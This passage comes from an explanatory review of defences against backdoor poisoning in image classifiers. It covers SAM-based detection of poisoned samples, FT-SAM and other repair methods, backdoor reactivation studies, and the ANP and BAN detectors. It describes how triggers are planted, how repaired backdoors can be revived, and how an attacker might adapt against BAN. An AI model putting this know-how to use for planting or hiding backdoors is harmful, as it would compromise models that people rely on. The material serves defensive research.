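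Results on a second dataset show a similar pattern. According to the paper's text, this dataset is GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, but it is labelled "Tiny" in the caption of the results table. The average gain over eight attacks was 53.8 points for Beatrix, 34.1 for activation clustering and 8.1 for SCAn. SCAn's true positive rate fell by 2.2 to 6.6 points for four of the eight attacks but rose from zero to 71.1% for WaNet. Zhang and colleagues tested Spectre and Spectral Signatures on this dataset only against the all-to-all attack, because the other attacks violated the assumptions of both methods.

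SAM improved detection at every poisoning ratio tested on CIFAR-10 (0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%), with substantial gains at 0.5% and 1%. At 0.1%, the average true positive rate stayed below 60% even with SAM, because the backdoor had formed only partly and there was less to detect. False positives also matter more at this ratio. At a false positive rate of 1%, the defender would lose about 500 clean images to find at most 30 poisoned ones on average.

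The experiments also assume that the defender has images known to be clean. Zhang and colleagues took 250 per class from the test set, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. This requirement is common, and Beatrix and SCAn already had it, but it is substantial because someone who downloads an untrusted dataset would have to collect or check these images separately. Zhu and colleagues use the same number of clean images to weaken a backdoor in a trained network, so a defender who has them can use either approach.

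Methods other than SAM can also widen the gap between clean and poisoned samples. 闫 and 尤 (2026), in *基于反向遗忘的后门毒化样本检测* ("Detecting backdoor-poisoned samples by reverse forgetting"), start with a network that already has the backdoor. They train it to forget the clean majority quickly while it keeps learning from suspicious samples. The entropy of each prediction, a measure of how evenly the network spreads probability over the classes, then separates clean samples from poisoned ones.

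Across four well-known attacks, this method had an average true positive rate of 99.28% and a false positive rate of 0.06%. At those rates, it would miss 18 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 example and wrongly flag about 30 clean ones. Beatrix with SAM finds nearly as many poisoned images on average but wrongly flags about 1,300 clean ones. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues averaged over ten attacks, including some designed to be hard to detect.

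### Why SAM strengthens backdoor neurons

Zhang and colleagues support their method with a proposition about backdoor neurons. They assume a two-layer network and a single sample, and keep only the first-order effect of ρ. Under these assumptions, SAM enhances the activations of the neurons with the highest TAC and suppresses others.

This is compatible with the result of Andriushchenko and colleagues, who showed for the same kind of network that every SAM step contains a term that lowers activations. The step also contains an enlarged data-fitting term, which raises the activation of a neuron that supports the sample's label. If the data-fitting term has a larger effect than the term that lowers activations, the neuron ends up more active than it would after an SGD step.

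Take a patched cat with the label "airplane" and represent it by two inputs, one for the cat and one for the patch, both equal to 1. A trigger neuron responds only to the patch and has an outgoing weight of 1, so it supports "airplane". A cat neuron responds only to the cat and has an outgoing weight of −1. The output is 0 and the target is 1. With η = ρ = 0.1, one step has these effects:

| | Trigger neuron | Cat neuron |
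|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation before the step | 1 | 1 |
| After an SGD step | 1.200 | 0.800 |
| Data-fitting term in SAM | +0.249 | −0.249 |
| Activation-lowering term in SAM | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| After a SAM step | 1.241 | 0.743 |

SAM raises the trigger neuron by 0.24 instead of 0.20 and lowers the cat neuron by 0.26 instead of 0.20. The lowering term acts on both but is too small to cancel the trigger neuron's extra gain. In general, SAM raises an active neuron by more than SGD does if

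aⱼG² > e σ(zⱼ),

where aⱼ is the neuron's outgoing weight, σ(zⱼ) its activation, G the length of the output's gradient, and e the amount by which the output falls short of the target. In the example, the left side is 6 and the right side is 1. A neuron with a negative outgoing weight can never meet the condition, so SAM lowers it further.

The same arithmetic applies without a trigger, for example to a neuron that detects fur when the network trains on a correctly labelled image of a cat. In the CIFAR-10 example, 95% of the images are clean, and their gradients also change the shared weights. A calculation with one sample therefore cannot show that SAM strengthens backdoor neurons more than neurons for ordinary features over the whole of training, so that evidence has to come from trained networks.

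Zhang and colleagues examined the 20% of neurons with the highest TAC in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18. These neurons had larger weights and clearly higher TAC after training with SAM than after ordinary training. Across the whole layer, SAM mainly increased weight norms that were already large. Because TAC and weight norm tend to rise together, these norms belonged largely to the backdoor neurons.

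The features of the poisoned images also moved further from the centre of the clean images in the target class. The silhouette coefficient measures this separation by comparing each sample's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, with higher values for tighter and better separated groups. With SAM, it rose from 0.19 to 0.32 for BadNets and from 0.28 to 0.54 for SSBA.

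SAM's effect depends on the training data. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored network with SAM on clean images, the weight norms of the backdoor neurons fell. The data contained no poisoned samples, so responding to the trigger did not lower the training loss.

### Which account of feature learning fits?

The studies of feature learning did not measure backdoor triggers, so any prediction about triggers is an inference from their results on other features.

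Springer and colleagues' explanation seems to predict the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Under that explanation, the ascent point weakens whichever feature the network has learned best, which helps the network learn the others. A white patch that always appears with the label "airplane" is easy to learn, so SAM should suppress the trigger feature and improve the features of the animals and vehicles.

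Better detection alone would not rule this out. If a patched cat kept more of its cat features, it would stand out more among the airplanes, and a detector could find it even if the trigger had become weaker. But Zhang and colleagues observed higher TAC in the neurons that already responded most to the trigger and lower activations in others, which is difficult to explain by balancing.

These results conflict more with Springer and colleagues' explanation than with their data. SAM also improved the easy feature in several of their probe tests, and a strong, easy trigger could improve in the same way. Their explanation comes from a small network in which both features support every label. In a cat image with a trigger patch and the label "airplane", the patch and the cat support different labels, so the balancing argument may not apply.

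These results fit better with Andriushchenko and colleagues' idea that SAM suppresses redundant activations. The network cannot predict "airplane" from a cat's fur, so it needs the trigger neurons unless it memorises each poisoned image separately. SAM could then strengthen these neurons while reducing activity elsewhere, which would make the poisoned samples more distinct.

Clean-label attacks test this idea, because a network can classify a correctly labelled airplane without using the patch added to it. If the trigger were redundant, SAM should suppress it and make detection worse. For LC, detection instead rose from 2.2% to 99.9% with Beatrix and from zero to 100% with activation clustering. However, this attack usually distorts the airplanes first to make their natural features less useful, so the trigger is not really redundant and the result is at most weak evidence against the account.

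Two other findings would predict stronger triggers in some cases. Kim and colleagues found that SAM-trained networks memorise more of the unusual but correctly labelled images, and a trigger is also a rare pattern when the poisoning ratio is low. Moon and colleagues showed that SAM can amplify minor features first, which might apply to a faint trigger such as Blended's, although their proofs are for much simpler networks.

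Measuring TAC throughout training, with both SGD and SAM, would help distinguish these explanations. If SAM mainly balances features, it should strengthen triggers that are hard to learn and weaken those that are easy to learn. If it strengthens whatever features help predict the labels, it should strengthen both kinds of trigger.

### Triggers that are hard to learn

The attacks needed for such a test already exist. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) object that many detectors assume a trigger is easier to learn than an image's ordinary features. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and WaNet triggers and tracked clean accuracy and attack success over the first ten epochs. They used three versions of each attack: one target label for all poisoned images, all-to-all labels, and a random label for each poisoned image.

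With a single target label, the attack success rate quickly approached 100%. With all-to-all or random labels, it stayed below clean accuracy, and with random labels it was close to zero in some cases. The all-to-all rule is harder because the network must recognise both the patch and the object, such as the airplane in a patched image that it should label "automobile". Random labels contain no consistent rule that connects the trigger to a class.

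This undermines three signs that detectors commonly use. Poisoned samples may not reach a low loss early in training. The model's predictions on them may depend on large parts of the image instead of a small patch. Those predictions may also be as sensitive to changes in the pixels or weights as predictions on clean samples, whereas a simple BadNets trigger usually keeps its effect under such changes.

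In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, though, the all-to-all BadNets attack was not especially hard to detect even without SAM. Activation clustering found 97.8% of the poisoned samples with almost no false alarms. Spectre and Spectral Signatures found over 99%, but they wrongly flagged more than 10% of the clean images. Only Beatrix had much room to improve its detection rate, which rose from 27.3% to 99.2% with SAM. This leaves too little variation to tell whether SAM strengthens hard triggers more than easy ones.

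Hou and colleagues found that all-to-all BadNets samples were separate from clean ones in the early and middle layers but less separate in the later ones. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect result for activation clustering, which normally uses the last hidden layer. The two studies used different poisoning ratios, 10% and 5%, and may also have trained their networks differently.

In response, Hou and colleagues built FLARE, a detector that uses all the hidden layers. Each channel produces a grid of activations for an image, and FLARE records the most unusual value in the grid, judged against the channel's normal mean and variance. It combines these values into one vector per image, reduces the number of dimensions and divides the dataset into two clusters.

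Features that distinguish the ordinary classes can split the clean images into many small clusters. To avoid this, FLARE drops the last layers one at a time until the clean images no longer split up this way. It then flags the cluster that stays intact over the wider range of density thresholds, since samples that share a trigger tend to lie close together. Hou and colleagues report that it works against 22 attacks, including all-to-all and random-label versions. It needs no clean reference images.

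FLARE also extracts its features from a network trained on the poisoned data, so a defender could train that network with SAM. Random-label attacks would be a harder test of this combination, because they have no single target label towards which SAM could strengthen the trigger neurons. Zhang and colleagues did not include them in their ten attacks.

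## Fine-tuning on clean data to remove a backdoor

A defender who has only a finished model cannot filter its training data, but can train the model further on images known to be clean. This fine-tuning removes some backdoors and barely affects others. FT-SAM, a method from Zhu and colleagues, replaces the ordinary updates with SAM and works against many more attacks, but later studies found that the backdoor can return.

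### Why ordinary fine-tuning often fails

Zhu and colleagues examined one failure in detail. They planted a backdoor in a PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack. They then fine-tuned the network for 100 epochs on a clean set 5% the size of the training set. The ASR only fell from 97.7% to 82.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.5%.

They attribute this to how well the network already fits clean images. An image classified with 99.9% confidence barely affects the gradient. With 2,500 images in batches of 256, 100 epochs is about 1,000 steps, and most of them are tiny.

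Measurements on the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer support this explanation. The neurons' weight norms (the lengths of their incoming weight vectors) hardly changed during fine-tuning. Gradients were small for every neuron and no larger for those with a high trigger-activated change (TAC). After fine-tuning, the triggered images still formed a separate cluster in the network's activations.

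Clean images also provide little training signal against the rule "patch means airplane", because the rule doesn't affect the loss on an image without a patch. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore remove a backdoor only when other changes to the network happen to disrupt it. With the same amount of clean data, fine-tuning reduced the ASR to below 2% for the BadNets and WaNet attacks but left it at 90% for SSBA and 94% for LF.

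### How FT-SAM changes the weights

The defender does not know the trigger and so cannot calculate TAC, but can see the weights. Zhu and colleagues found that neurons with a high TAC tend to have large weight norms. FT-SAM therefore fine-tunes on batches of clean images with adaptive SAM, whose ascent step moves larger weights further. With equal gradients, a weight of 2 moves four times as far as a weight of 1.

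On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used adaptive SAM with ρ = 2. This value is not comparable with the usual 0.05 for SAM, because adaptive SAM limits changes relative to the size of each weight. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the network's roughly 11 million weights, would change each one by about 0.06%.

A model with two weights illustrates how SAM can enlarge a gradient that has become very small. Let the score for "cat" over "airplane" be 2c − 4p, where c is the strength of the cat features and p is the response to the patch. A clean cat image has c = 2 and p = 0.1, because its bright corner slightly resembles the patch. Its score is 3.6, so the model gives the wrong label a probability of 2.7%. An ordinary gradient step on this image lowers the patch weight by only 0.003 times the learning rate.

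With ρ = 0.5, the ascent point lowers the cat weight from 2 to 1.0 and raises the patch weight from 4 to 4.2. The wrong label now has a probability of 16.9%, and the step lowers the patch weight by 0.017 times the learning rate, about six times as much as without SAM. The model already fitted this image well, but SAM lets it learn more from the image, which teaches it to rely less on the patch.

Zhu and colleagues observed something similar with FT-SAM. Gradients were larger for neurons with a higher TAC, and the neurons with the largest norms changed most. Weight norms fell overall and became more even. Triggered images no longer formed their own cluster but lay close to the clean ones. SAM does not always reduce weight norms, since Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it increased the total weight norm in their two-layer network.

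If large weights are the problem, a penalty on all weights might be enough. Zhu and colleagues tried this by adding γ‖w‖² to the loss during ordinary fine-tuning. The averages below are for six attacks, in per cent:

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.2 | 61.5 |
| With penalty, γ = 0.005 | 91.7 | 12.2 |
| With penalty, γ = 0.01 | 89.9 | 6.5 |
| FT-SAM | 92.4 | 3.1 |

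The penalty accounts for much of the possible reduction in attack success rate, which supports the idea that large weights matter. But it also shrinks weights that the network needs for clean images, and at γ = 0.05, clean accuracy fell below 50% for all six attacks.

The adaptive scaling contributes less than SAM itself. Averaged over ten attacks, FT-SAM had an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.2% and a clean accuracy of 91.0% without the scaling, and 2.5% and 92.1% with it. The difference was largest for the Trojan attack, where the ASR was 14.0% without the scaling and 4.1% with it.

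### Comparison with earlier methods

Zhu and colleagues compared FT-SAM with several other ways of repairing a trained model. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes the neurons that raise the loss most when perturbed. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes one copy of the model and uses it to guide another. I-BAU searches for a single change to the input that causes errors on many images, then trains the model to resist it. Each method had clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table shows percentages averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10.

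| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.2 | 95.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.8 | 38.8 |
| ANP | 90.8 | 30.1 |
| NAD | 91.5 | 23.7 |
| Fine-pruning | 92.1 | 21.7 |
| I-BAU | 88.2 | 5.7 |
| FT-SAM | 92.1 | 2.5 |

After FT-SAM, the attack with the highest ASR was Blended, at 4.9%. I-BAU was the only other method in the table with a low average ASR, but it reduced clean accuracy by three points.

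FT-SAM raised average clean accuracy across all ten attacks only because of two clean-label attacks, which had left the original networks at about 84.5%. At a poisoning ratio of 10%, such an attack alters every airplane image in CIFAR-10, so those networks probably recognised few airplanes without the trigger. Fine-tuning on clean airplane images corrected this. For the other eight attacks, FT-SAM lowered average clean accuracy from 92.9% to 92.4%.

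The next table gives clean accuracy and then ASR for other settings. The CIFAR-10 row uses a different network, VGG19-BN, and averages results over ten attacks, while the other two rows average over eight.

| Dataset | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | I-BAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19-BN | 87.9 / 87.4 | 89.6 / 16.4 | 86.5 / 5.8 | 89.2 / 2.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 56.4 / 89.6 | 55.8 / 41.8 | 52.4 / 60.5 | 52.2 / 1.2 |
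| GTSRB | 97.4 / 97.7 | 98.1 / 62.4 | 93.7 / 6.4 | 97.0 / 0.6 |

The ASR stays low throughout, but FT-SAM lowers accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 4.2 points, a large drop for a model that starts at 56%. Zhu and colleagues raised ρ from 2 to 8 for Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB. They report that a wide range of values works, but that small ones may fail to remove complex backdoors. A defender who does not know the trigger can monitor only clean accuracy, which does not show whether ρ is large enough.

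Pruning before FT-SAM made it less effective at removing backdoors. Across eight attacks, pruning followed by ordinary fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 18.5%. Replacing ordinary fine-tuning with FT-SAM reduced this to 9.8%, but FT-SAM alone reached 2.4%.

### How much clean data it needs

Zhu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with more and fewer clean images. Each cell gives average clean accuracy and then ASR.

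| Clean images | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 92.2 / 33.3 | 92.5 / 2.3 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 91.8 / 38.8 | 92.1 / 2.5 |
| 500 (1%) | 91.1 / 48.3 | 90.4 / 2.2 |

With only 50 images per class, FT-SAM reduces the ASR as much as it does with 5,000 images, but accuracy is about two points lower. Increasing the clean data from 2,500 to 5,000 images helps ordinary fine-tuning only a little, which suggests that a shortage of data is not its main problem.

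FT-SAM also worked when the attacker had poisoned less of the training set. The average ASR afterwards was 3.9% at a poisoning ratio of 5% and 3.2% at 1%. The paper reports identical figures for ordinary fine-tuning at both ratios, probably because of a copying error, so they cannot be used as a baseline for both.

*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) reports that clean images from the same distribution as the training data preserve accuracy but are less effective at neutralising backdoors. Zhu and colleagues used such images in all of these tests.

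### Opposite effects on clean and poisoned data

Zhang and colleagues found that SAM strengthens backdoor neurons when the training data contain poisoned samples. FT-SAM, which uses SAM to fine-tune the model on clean data, weakens the same neurons. The two results are compatible because SAM stabilises whatever behaviour fits the training labels.

The two-weight model shows both effects. One example is a cat image with a patch and the label "airplane", where c = 2 and p = 2. The model already classifies it as an airplane with 98% confidence. The ascent step lowers the patch weight from 4 to 2.2, because this raises the loss on the poisoned image. After this step, the model no longer predicts "airplane", and the gradient update strongly increases the patch weight. The table shows the change in the patch weight, divided by the learning rate, when each image has its own ascent point.

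| Image | Ordinary step | SAM step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cat, labelled "cat" | −0.003 | −0.017 |
| Patched cat, labelled "airplane" | +0.036 | +1.232 |
| Average with 5% patched images | −0.001 | +0.045 |

The patch weight falls if the data are all clean, but rises if 5% of the images carry the patch and the attacker's label, because their larger gradients outweigh those of the clean images. SAM amplifies both changes. The numbers are only illustrative, since in a real network the backdoor depends on many neurons and the ascent point depends on the whole batch.

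FT-SAM therefore depends on its fine-tuning images being clean. A few poisoned images could preserve the backdoor or strengthen it, though neither team tested this. It also matters which images the loss is flat on, because a model can have low sharpness on clean images without having it on triggered images with the attacker's label, and vice versa. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that backdoors in broad, flat regions of the loss surface survive clean fine-tuning better than those in narrow ones.

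### Newer removal methods

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, propose that a backdoored model sits in a sharper minimum than a clean one because it has to learn two kinds of data. For four attacks on CIFAR-10, they found a clearly higher λ_max in the backdoored networks after 100 epochs. Their theorem is weaker evidence because it compares upper limits on the curvature for clean and poisoned samples, and a higher limit does not imply a higher actual value.

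Their method, Fisher-information purification (FIP), fine-tunes on clean data with two additions to the loss:

L(w) + a·Tr(F) + (b/2) Σ F̄ᵢ(wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)².

F is the Fisher information matrix, and its trace is the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability. This trace approximates the trace of the Hessian and takes less computation, so the middle term favours flat minima. The last term helps preserve accuracy on clean images. In it, w̄ᵢ is a weight's value in the backdoored model, and F̄ᵢ measures how important that weight is for clean images. Important weights can change only a little, while the others can change more freely. The constants a and b set the strength of the two terms.

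Karim and colleagues compared FIP with FT-SAM on four datasets. The table shows the average reduction in each measure, in percentage points. A good method has a large first figure and a small second one.

| Dataset | FT-SAM: ASR | Accuracy | FIP: ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 4.5 | 95.9 | 2.3 |
| GTSRB | 96.1 | 3.6 | 97.5 | 1.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 93.9 | 5.9 | 96.1 | 3.1 |
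| ImageNet | 94.8 | 4.2 | 95.4 | 2.4 |

FT-SAM and FIP both remove most of the attack's effect, but FIP's main advantage is that it loses roughly half as much accuracy. On CIFAR-10, FIP also reduced the success rate of an attack called CBA to 14.6%, while FT-SAM reduced it only to 18.8%. A faster version of FIP updates only the singular values of each weight matrix, which cuts the running time by a factor of almost five.

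The size of FIP's advantage is uncertain because FT-SAM did much worse in this comparison than in other papers. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, Karim and colleagues report that FT-SAM lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 86.2%, whereas Zhu and colleagues report a rise from 91.8% to 92.2%. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall from 94.0% to 92.9% in an independent test. Differences in tuning or clean data may explain part of the gap.

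Other methods push the model away from its backdoored weights more directly. Feature shift tuning (FST), introduced in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), makes the final layer differ from the original one, which forces the features to change too. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) extends this idea to the model's weights in general with D3, a method that moves them as far as possible from their starting point while keeping the loss on clean images low. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) instead tries to reconstruct how the unknown trigger changes the activations.

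FT-SAM is no longer the best of these methods by ASR and accuracy. In Min and colleagues' tests with four attacks on CIFAR-10, it averaged an ASR of 3.0% and an accuracy of 93.1%, while FST averaged 0.7% and 94.0%. However, in *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the evaluation set-up.

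Average accuracy can also hide serious damage to individual classes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) used D3 to repair a CIFAR-100 model with an Input-Aware backdoor, whose trigger differs from image to image. The ASR fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.7 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by about 25 points. When ANP removed a BadNets backdoor, overall accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, but accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52 points.

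In most of their tests, the worst-affected class was not the target class, so checking only the target class would not be enough. Song and colleagues did not test FT-SAM, and Zhu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unknown whether FT-SAM does similar damage to individual classes.

### Erased or only dormant?

A low ASR shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain much of the mechanism that responded to it. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), two of whom had worked on FT-SAM, investigated this possibility in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They compared the activations of backdoor neurons before and after repair, on a scale from 0 for a clean model to 1 for the backdoored one. FT-SAM had a relatively low score and FST a high one, even though FST had the lower ASR. They conclude that existing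 defences leave backdoors dormant instead of eliminating them.

They then tested whether slightly altered triggers would still work. For FT-SAM on CIFAR-10, the average ASR over seven attacks rose from 4.4% to 96.0%. Most of the effect on this dataset could be ordinary vulnerability to adversarial inputs rather than a return of the backdoor. In a control experiment, the same test succeeded 85.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 models that had never had a backdoor, compared with 93.9% on repaired models across all the defences. The evidence that the backdoor returned is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the rates were 39.8% for clean models and 71.0% for repaired ones.

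In a clearer test, Min and colleagues briefly trained repaired models further on data that included a few triggered images, and did the same with a model that had never had a backdoor. If a repair had erased the backdoor, the repaired model should have behaved like the model that never had one. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Attack | FT-SAM: after repair | After further training | Never backdoored: after further training |
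|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.1 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Blended | 2.0 | 78.9 | 8.1 |
| SSBA | 4.8 | 72.2 | 1.3 |
| LC | 3.1 | 97.9 | 1.3 |

The backdoor came back almost completely in the repaired models, while the clean model learned very little from the same images. FT-SAM must therefore have left traces that made the old behaviour easy to relearn. I-BAU, ANP and FST change a model in different ways but failed this test just as badly, so the weakness is not specific to SAM.

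The further training requires access to the model's weights, which an outside attacker would not normally have. But Min and colleagues also developed a test that changes only the inputs. It raised the ASR of repaired models by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean models, so it is more specific to backdoors than the altered triggers of Zhu, Liang and Wu.

To explain why the backdoor returned, Min and colleagues measured the ASR along the straight line in weight space between each repaired model and its backdoored original. With existing methods, the ASR rose by more than 20 points once the weights were more than halfway back to the original. They also tested an idealised repair, in which the defender knows the real trigger and trains on triggered images with correct labels. The ASR was then still no more than 2% at the same distance, and the backdoor did not return after further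 training. Existing methods seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, while the weights are still close to a region where it works.

Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), has the same structure as SAM but a different perturbation. It computes each gradient at

w + ρ(w₀ − w)/‖w₀ − w‖,

where w₀ stands for the backdoored weights. SAM moves in the direction that raises the loss most on the current batch, whereas PAM moves back towards the original model. The backdoor is stronger there, so the gradient contains more information about how to remove it. PAM also needs triggered images with correct labels, which it approximates by reconstructing a trigger from the model.

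After the further training, PAM's ASR was between 2.7% and 8.3% for the four attacks, compared with 72% to 100% for FT-SAM. PAM's accuracy before that training was 92.7%, slightly below FT-SAM's 93.1%. The difference in ASR supports the explanation based on distance from the backdoored weights, although PAM also uses reconstructed triggers, which FT-SAM does not.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that PAM resisted the return of BadNets and WaNet backdoors but was unreliable against other attacks, including the clean-label attacks SIG and Narcissus. With the paper's own method, BI-BAU, attacks still succeeded on an average of 12.5% of triggered images after reactivation attempts, whereas with most methods the backdoor returned almost completely.

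## Perturbing a finished model's weights to test for a backdoor

Repairing a backdoored model usually reduces its accuracy somewhat, so a defender would first like to know whether the model has a backdoor. Clean images alone do not reveal one, because backdoor neurons are mostly inactive on them. Perturbing the weights, as SAM does in its ascent step, can activate these neurons without the trigger. The defender changes the finished model's weights to raise its loss on clean images, then examines its errors.

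### How backdoor neurons react to weight changes

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, perturbed whole neurons instead of single weights. They multiplied each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias (the added constant) by 1 + ξ, with a separate δ and ξ for each neuron, both between −ε and ε. They used projected gradient descent to search for the values that most increased the loss on clean images.

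ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons by Wu and Wang's count, so the search needs few clean images. With ε = 0.4, a neuron's weights can change by 40%, much more than in FT-SAM.

On CIFAR-10, Wu and Wang compared a clean ResNet-18 with two backdoored ones. At the same ε, the backdoored models always made more errors, and in most of these errors they predicted the attacker's target class, although no image had a trigger. The clean model also made errors, but it predicted that class for a much smaller share of images.

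This happens because the perturbation can activate a backdoor neuron without the patch. Suppose that on a clean image, the neuron receives 2.0 from its weighted inputs and has a bias of −2.1. The sum is −0.1, so its ReLU output is zero. With ε = 0.4, the search can raise the weighted input to 2.8 and the bias to −1.26. The output is then 1.54, which pushes the answer towards "airplane".

BadNets also enlarges the target class, which might bias a perturbed model towards "airplane". To check this, Wu and Wang trained a clean model with extra, correctly labelled airplanes in place of the poisoned images. Its error rate under perturbation was close to that of the ordinary clean model. The clean-label attack SIG leaves the class sizes unchanged but still made the model more sensitive to perturbation.

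Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) uses this sensitivity to repair backdoored models. It multiplies each neuron's weights by a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the masks to keep the loss low both with and without the worst perturbation. It then removes the neurons with mask values below 0.2, without fine-tuning. With 500 clean images, ANP reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 92.5%. With 50 images, the ASR was 2.1%, but accuracy fell to 87.5%.

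The strength of the perturbation matters. The table shows the Blended attack's success rate (ASR, in per cent) after pruning for different numbers of search steps.

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 65.2 | 13.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| ε = 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 31.3 |

ANP misses backdoor neurons when its search is weak. When the search is very strong, many ordinary neurons also become sensitive, and ANP can no longer tell them apart from backdoor neurons.

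Other teams, including Zhu and colleagues, had less success with ANP. When Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran it with its default settings in *BAN*, the Blended attack still succeeded on 97.2% of triggered images.

### BAN: using the errors to detect a backdoor

Xu and colleagues use the same kind of perturbation to decide whether a model has a backdoor. Their method, BAN, has five steps for a CIFAR-10 model:

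1. Take 500 clean images from outside the model's training set.
2. Search for the neuron perturbation that raises the loss on these images most, with ε = 0.3 and 30 steps.
3. In the unperturbed model, find a mask over the activations that enter the final layer. The activations inside the mask should be enough to classify the clean images, and those outside it should not.
4. Run the clean images through the perturbed model, but pass only the activations outside the mask to the final layer.
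5. Count the answers. If a large share of the images goes to one class, the model counts as backdoored, with that class as the target.

Steps 1 and 2 alone were unreliable because the results varied a lot between repeated searches. The mask reduces this problem by removing most of the activations that the model needs for clean images. To find the mask m, BAN minimises

L(h·m) − L(h·(1 − m)) + λ|m|,

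where h stands for the activations and |m| for the sum of the mask values. The last term keeps the mask small. Without it, the easiest solution is a mask of all ones, which leaves nothing outside to examine.

After these steps, a small fully connected network with a BadNets backdoor classified 3,607 of 5,000 clean images as the target class, compared with 419 for a clean network of the same design.

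A small change in the penalty λ can change the mask a lot. In one example with 8,192 activations, the mask values added up to 7,898 at λ = 0.7 and only 597 at λ = 0.8. Xu and colleagues use 0.75. A defender can choose λ without knowing the trigger, because the choice depends only on the size of the mask.

### Detection rate and speed

Xu and colleagues' main comparison covers 360 CIFAR-10 models. For each of three architectures, they trained 20 clean models and 20 for each of five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Input-Aware and Bpp, which subtly reduces the number of colour levels in an image. The other detectors in the comparison try to reconstruct the trigger, either in the pixels (Neural Cleanse and Tabor) or through its effect on the activations (FeatureRE, Unicorn and BTI-DBF).

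| Detector | Backdoored models found (of 300) | Clean models wrongly flagged (of 60) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 158 | 0 | 60.6 |
| Tabor | 153 | 0 | 59.2 |
| FeatureRE | 211 | 10 | 72.5 |
| Unicorn | 243 | 20 | 78.6 |
| BTI-DBF, improved version | 260 | 9 | 86.4 |
| BAN | 290 | 0 | 97.2 |

BAN's lead over BTI-DBF is 10.8 percentage points here, although the paper's abstract gives 9.99. The BTI-DBF row shows a version that Xu and colleagues improved by adding BAN's penalty on mask size. With ResNet-18, the original BTI-DBF found 51 of 100 backdoored models, the improved version found 96, and BAN found 98. The penalty therefore accounts for nearly all of BAN's gain over the original on that network, and the weight perturbation can account for little of it. On the other two architectures, the improved BTI-DBF found 164 of 200 and BAN found 192, so the perturbation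 may matter more there.

The FeatureRE and Unicorn results depend on Xu and colleagues' tuning. With its default settings, FeatureRE failed even on BadNets, and Unicorn flagged every model, including the clean ones.

BAN is faster than BTI-DBF, particularly with many classes. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, BAN took 56 seconds per model and BTI-DBF took 77. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, BAN took 19 minutes and BTI-DBF took 97. FeatureRE searches each class in turn for a trigger and would need more than 400 hours on that subset. Across Tiny ImageNet and the ImageNet subset, BAN classified all 60 models correctly, and the improved BTI-DBF classified 53.

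BAN also flagged all 40 models with backdoors from two attacks that make clean and triggered images hard to tell apart by their activations, as did the improved BTI-DBF. Neither attack directly challenged BAN, because neither tries to make the model stable under weight perturbations. An attacker who controls training could do so with a loss that rewards correct answers on clean images even when the weights are perturbed. Xu and colleagues use such a loss to remove backdoors. Abad and colleagues recommend testing every defence against an attacker who adapts to it, and for BAN the obvious attack to try would be training with this loss.

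### Directional sharpness

BAN looks for one particular pattern of errors. Tan and colleagues propose a more general check for faults in training, which they call directional sharpness. It applies a short run of SAM-style updates to the finished model and measures how much the sharpness varies:

1. Draw a mini-batch of 16 examples from the training set.
2. Estimate the sharpness s on this batch to first order, with adaptive SAM's perturbation and ρ = 0.05. Record s² divided by the batch's loss.
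3. Update the weights with one SAM-style step at a learning rate of 0.0001.
4. After ten rounds, take the standard deviation of the logarithms of the ten recorded values.

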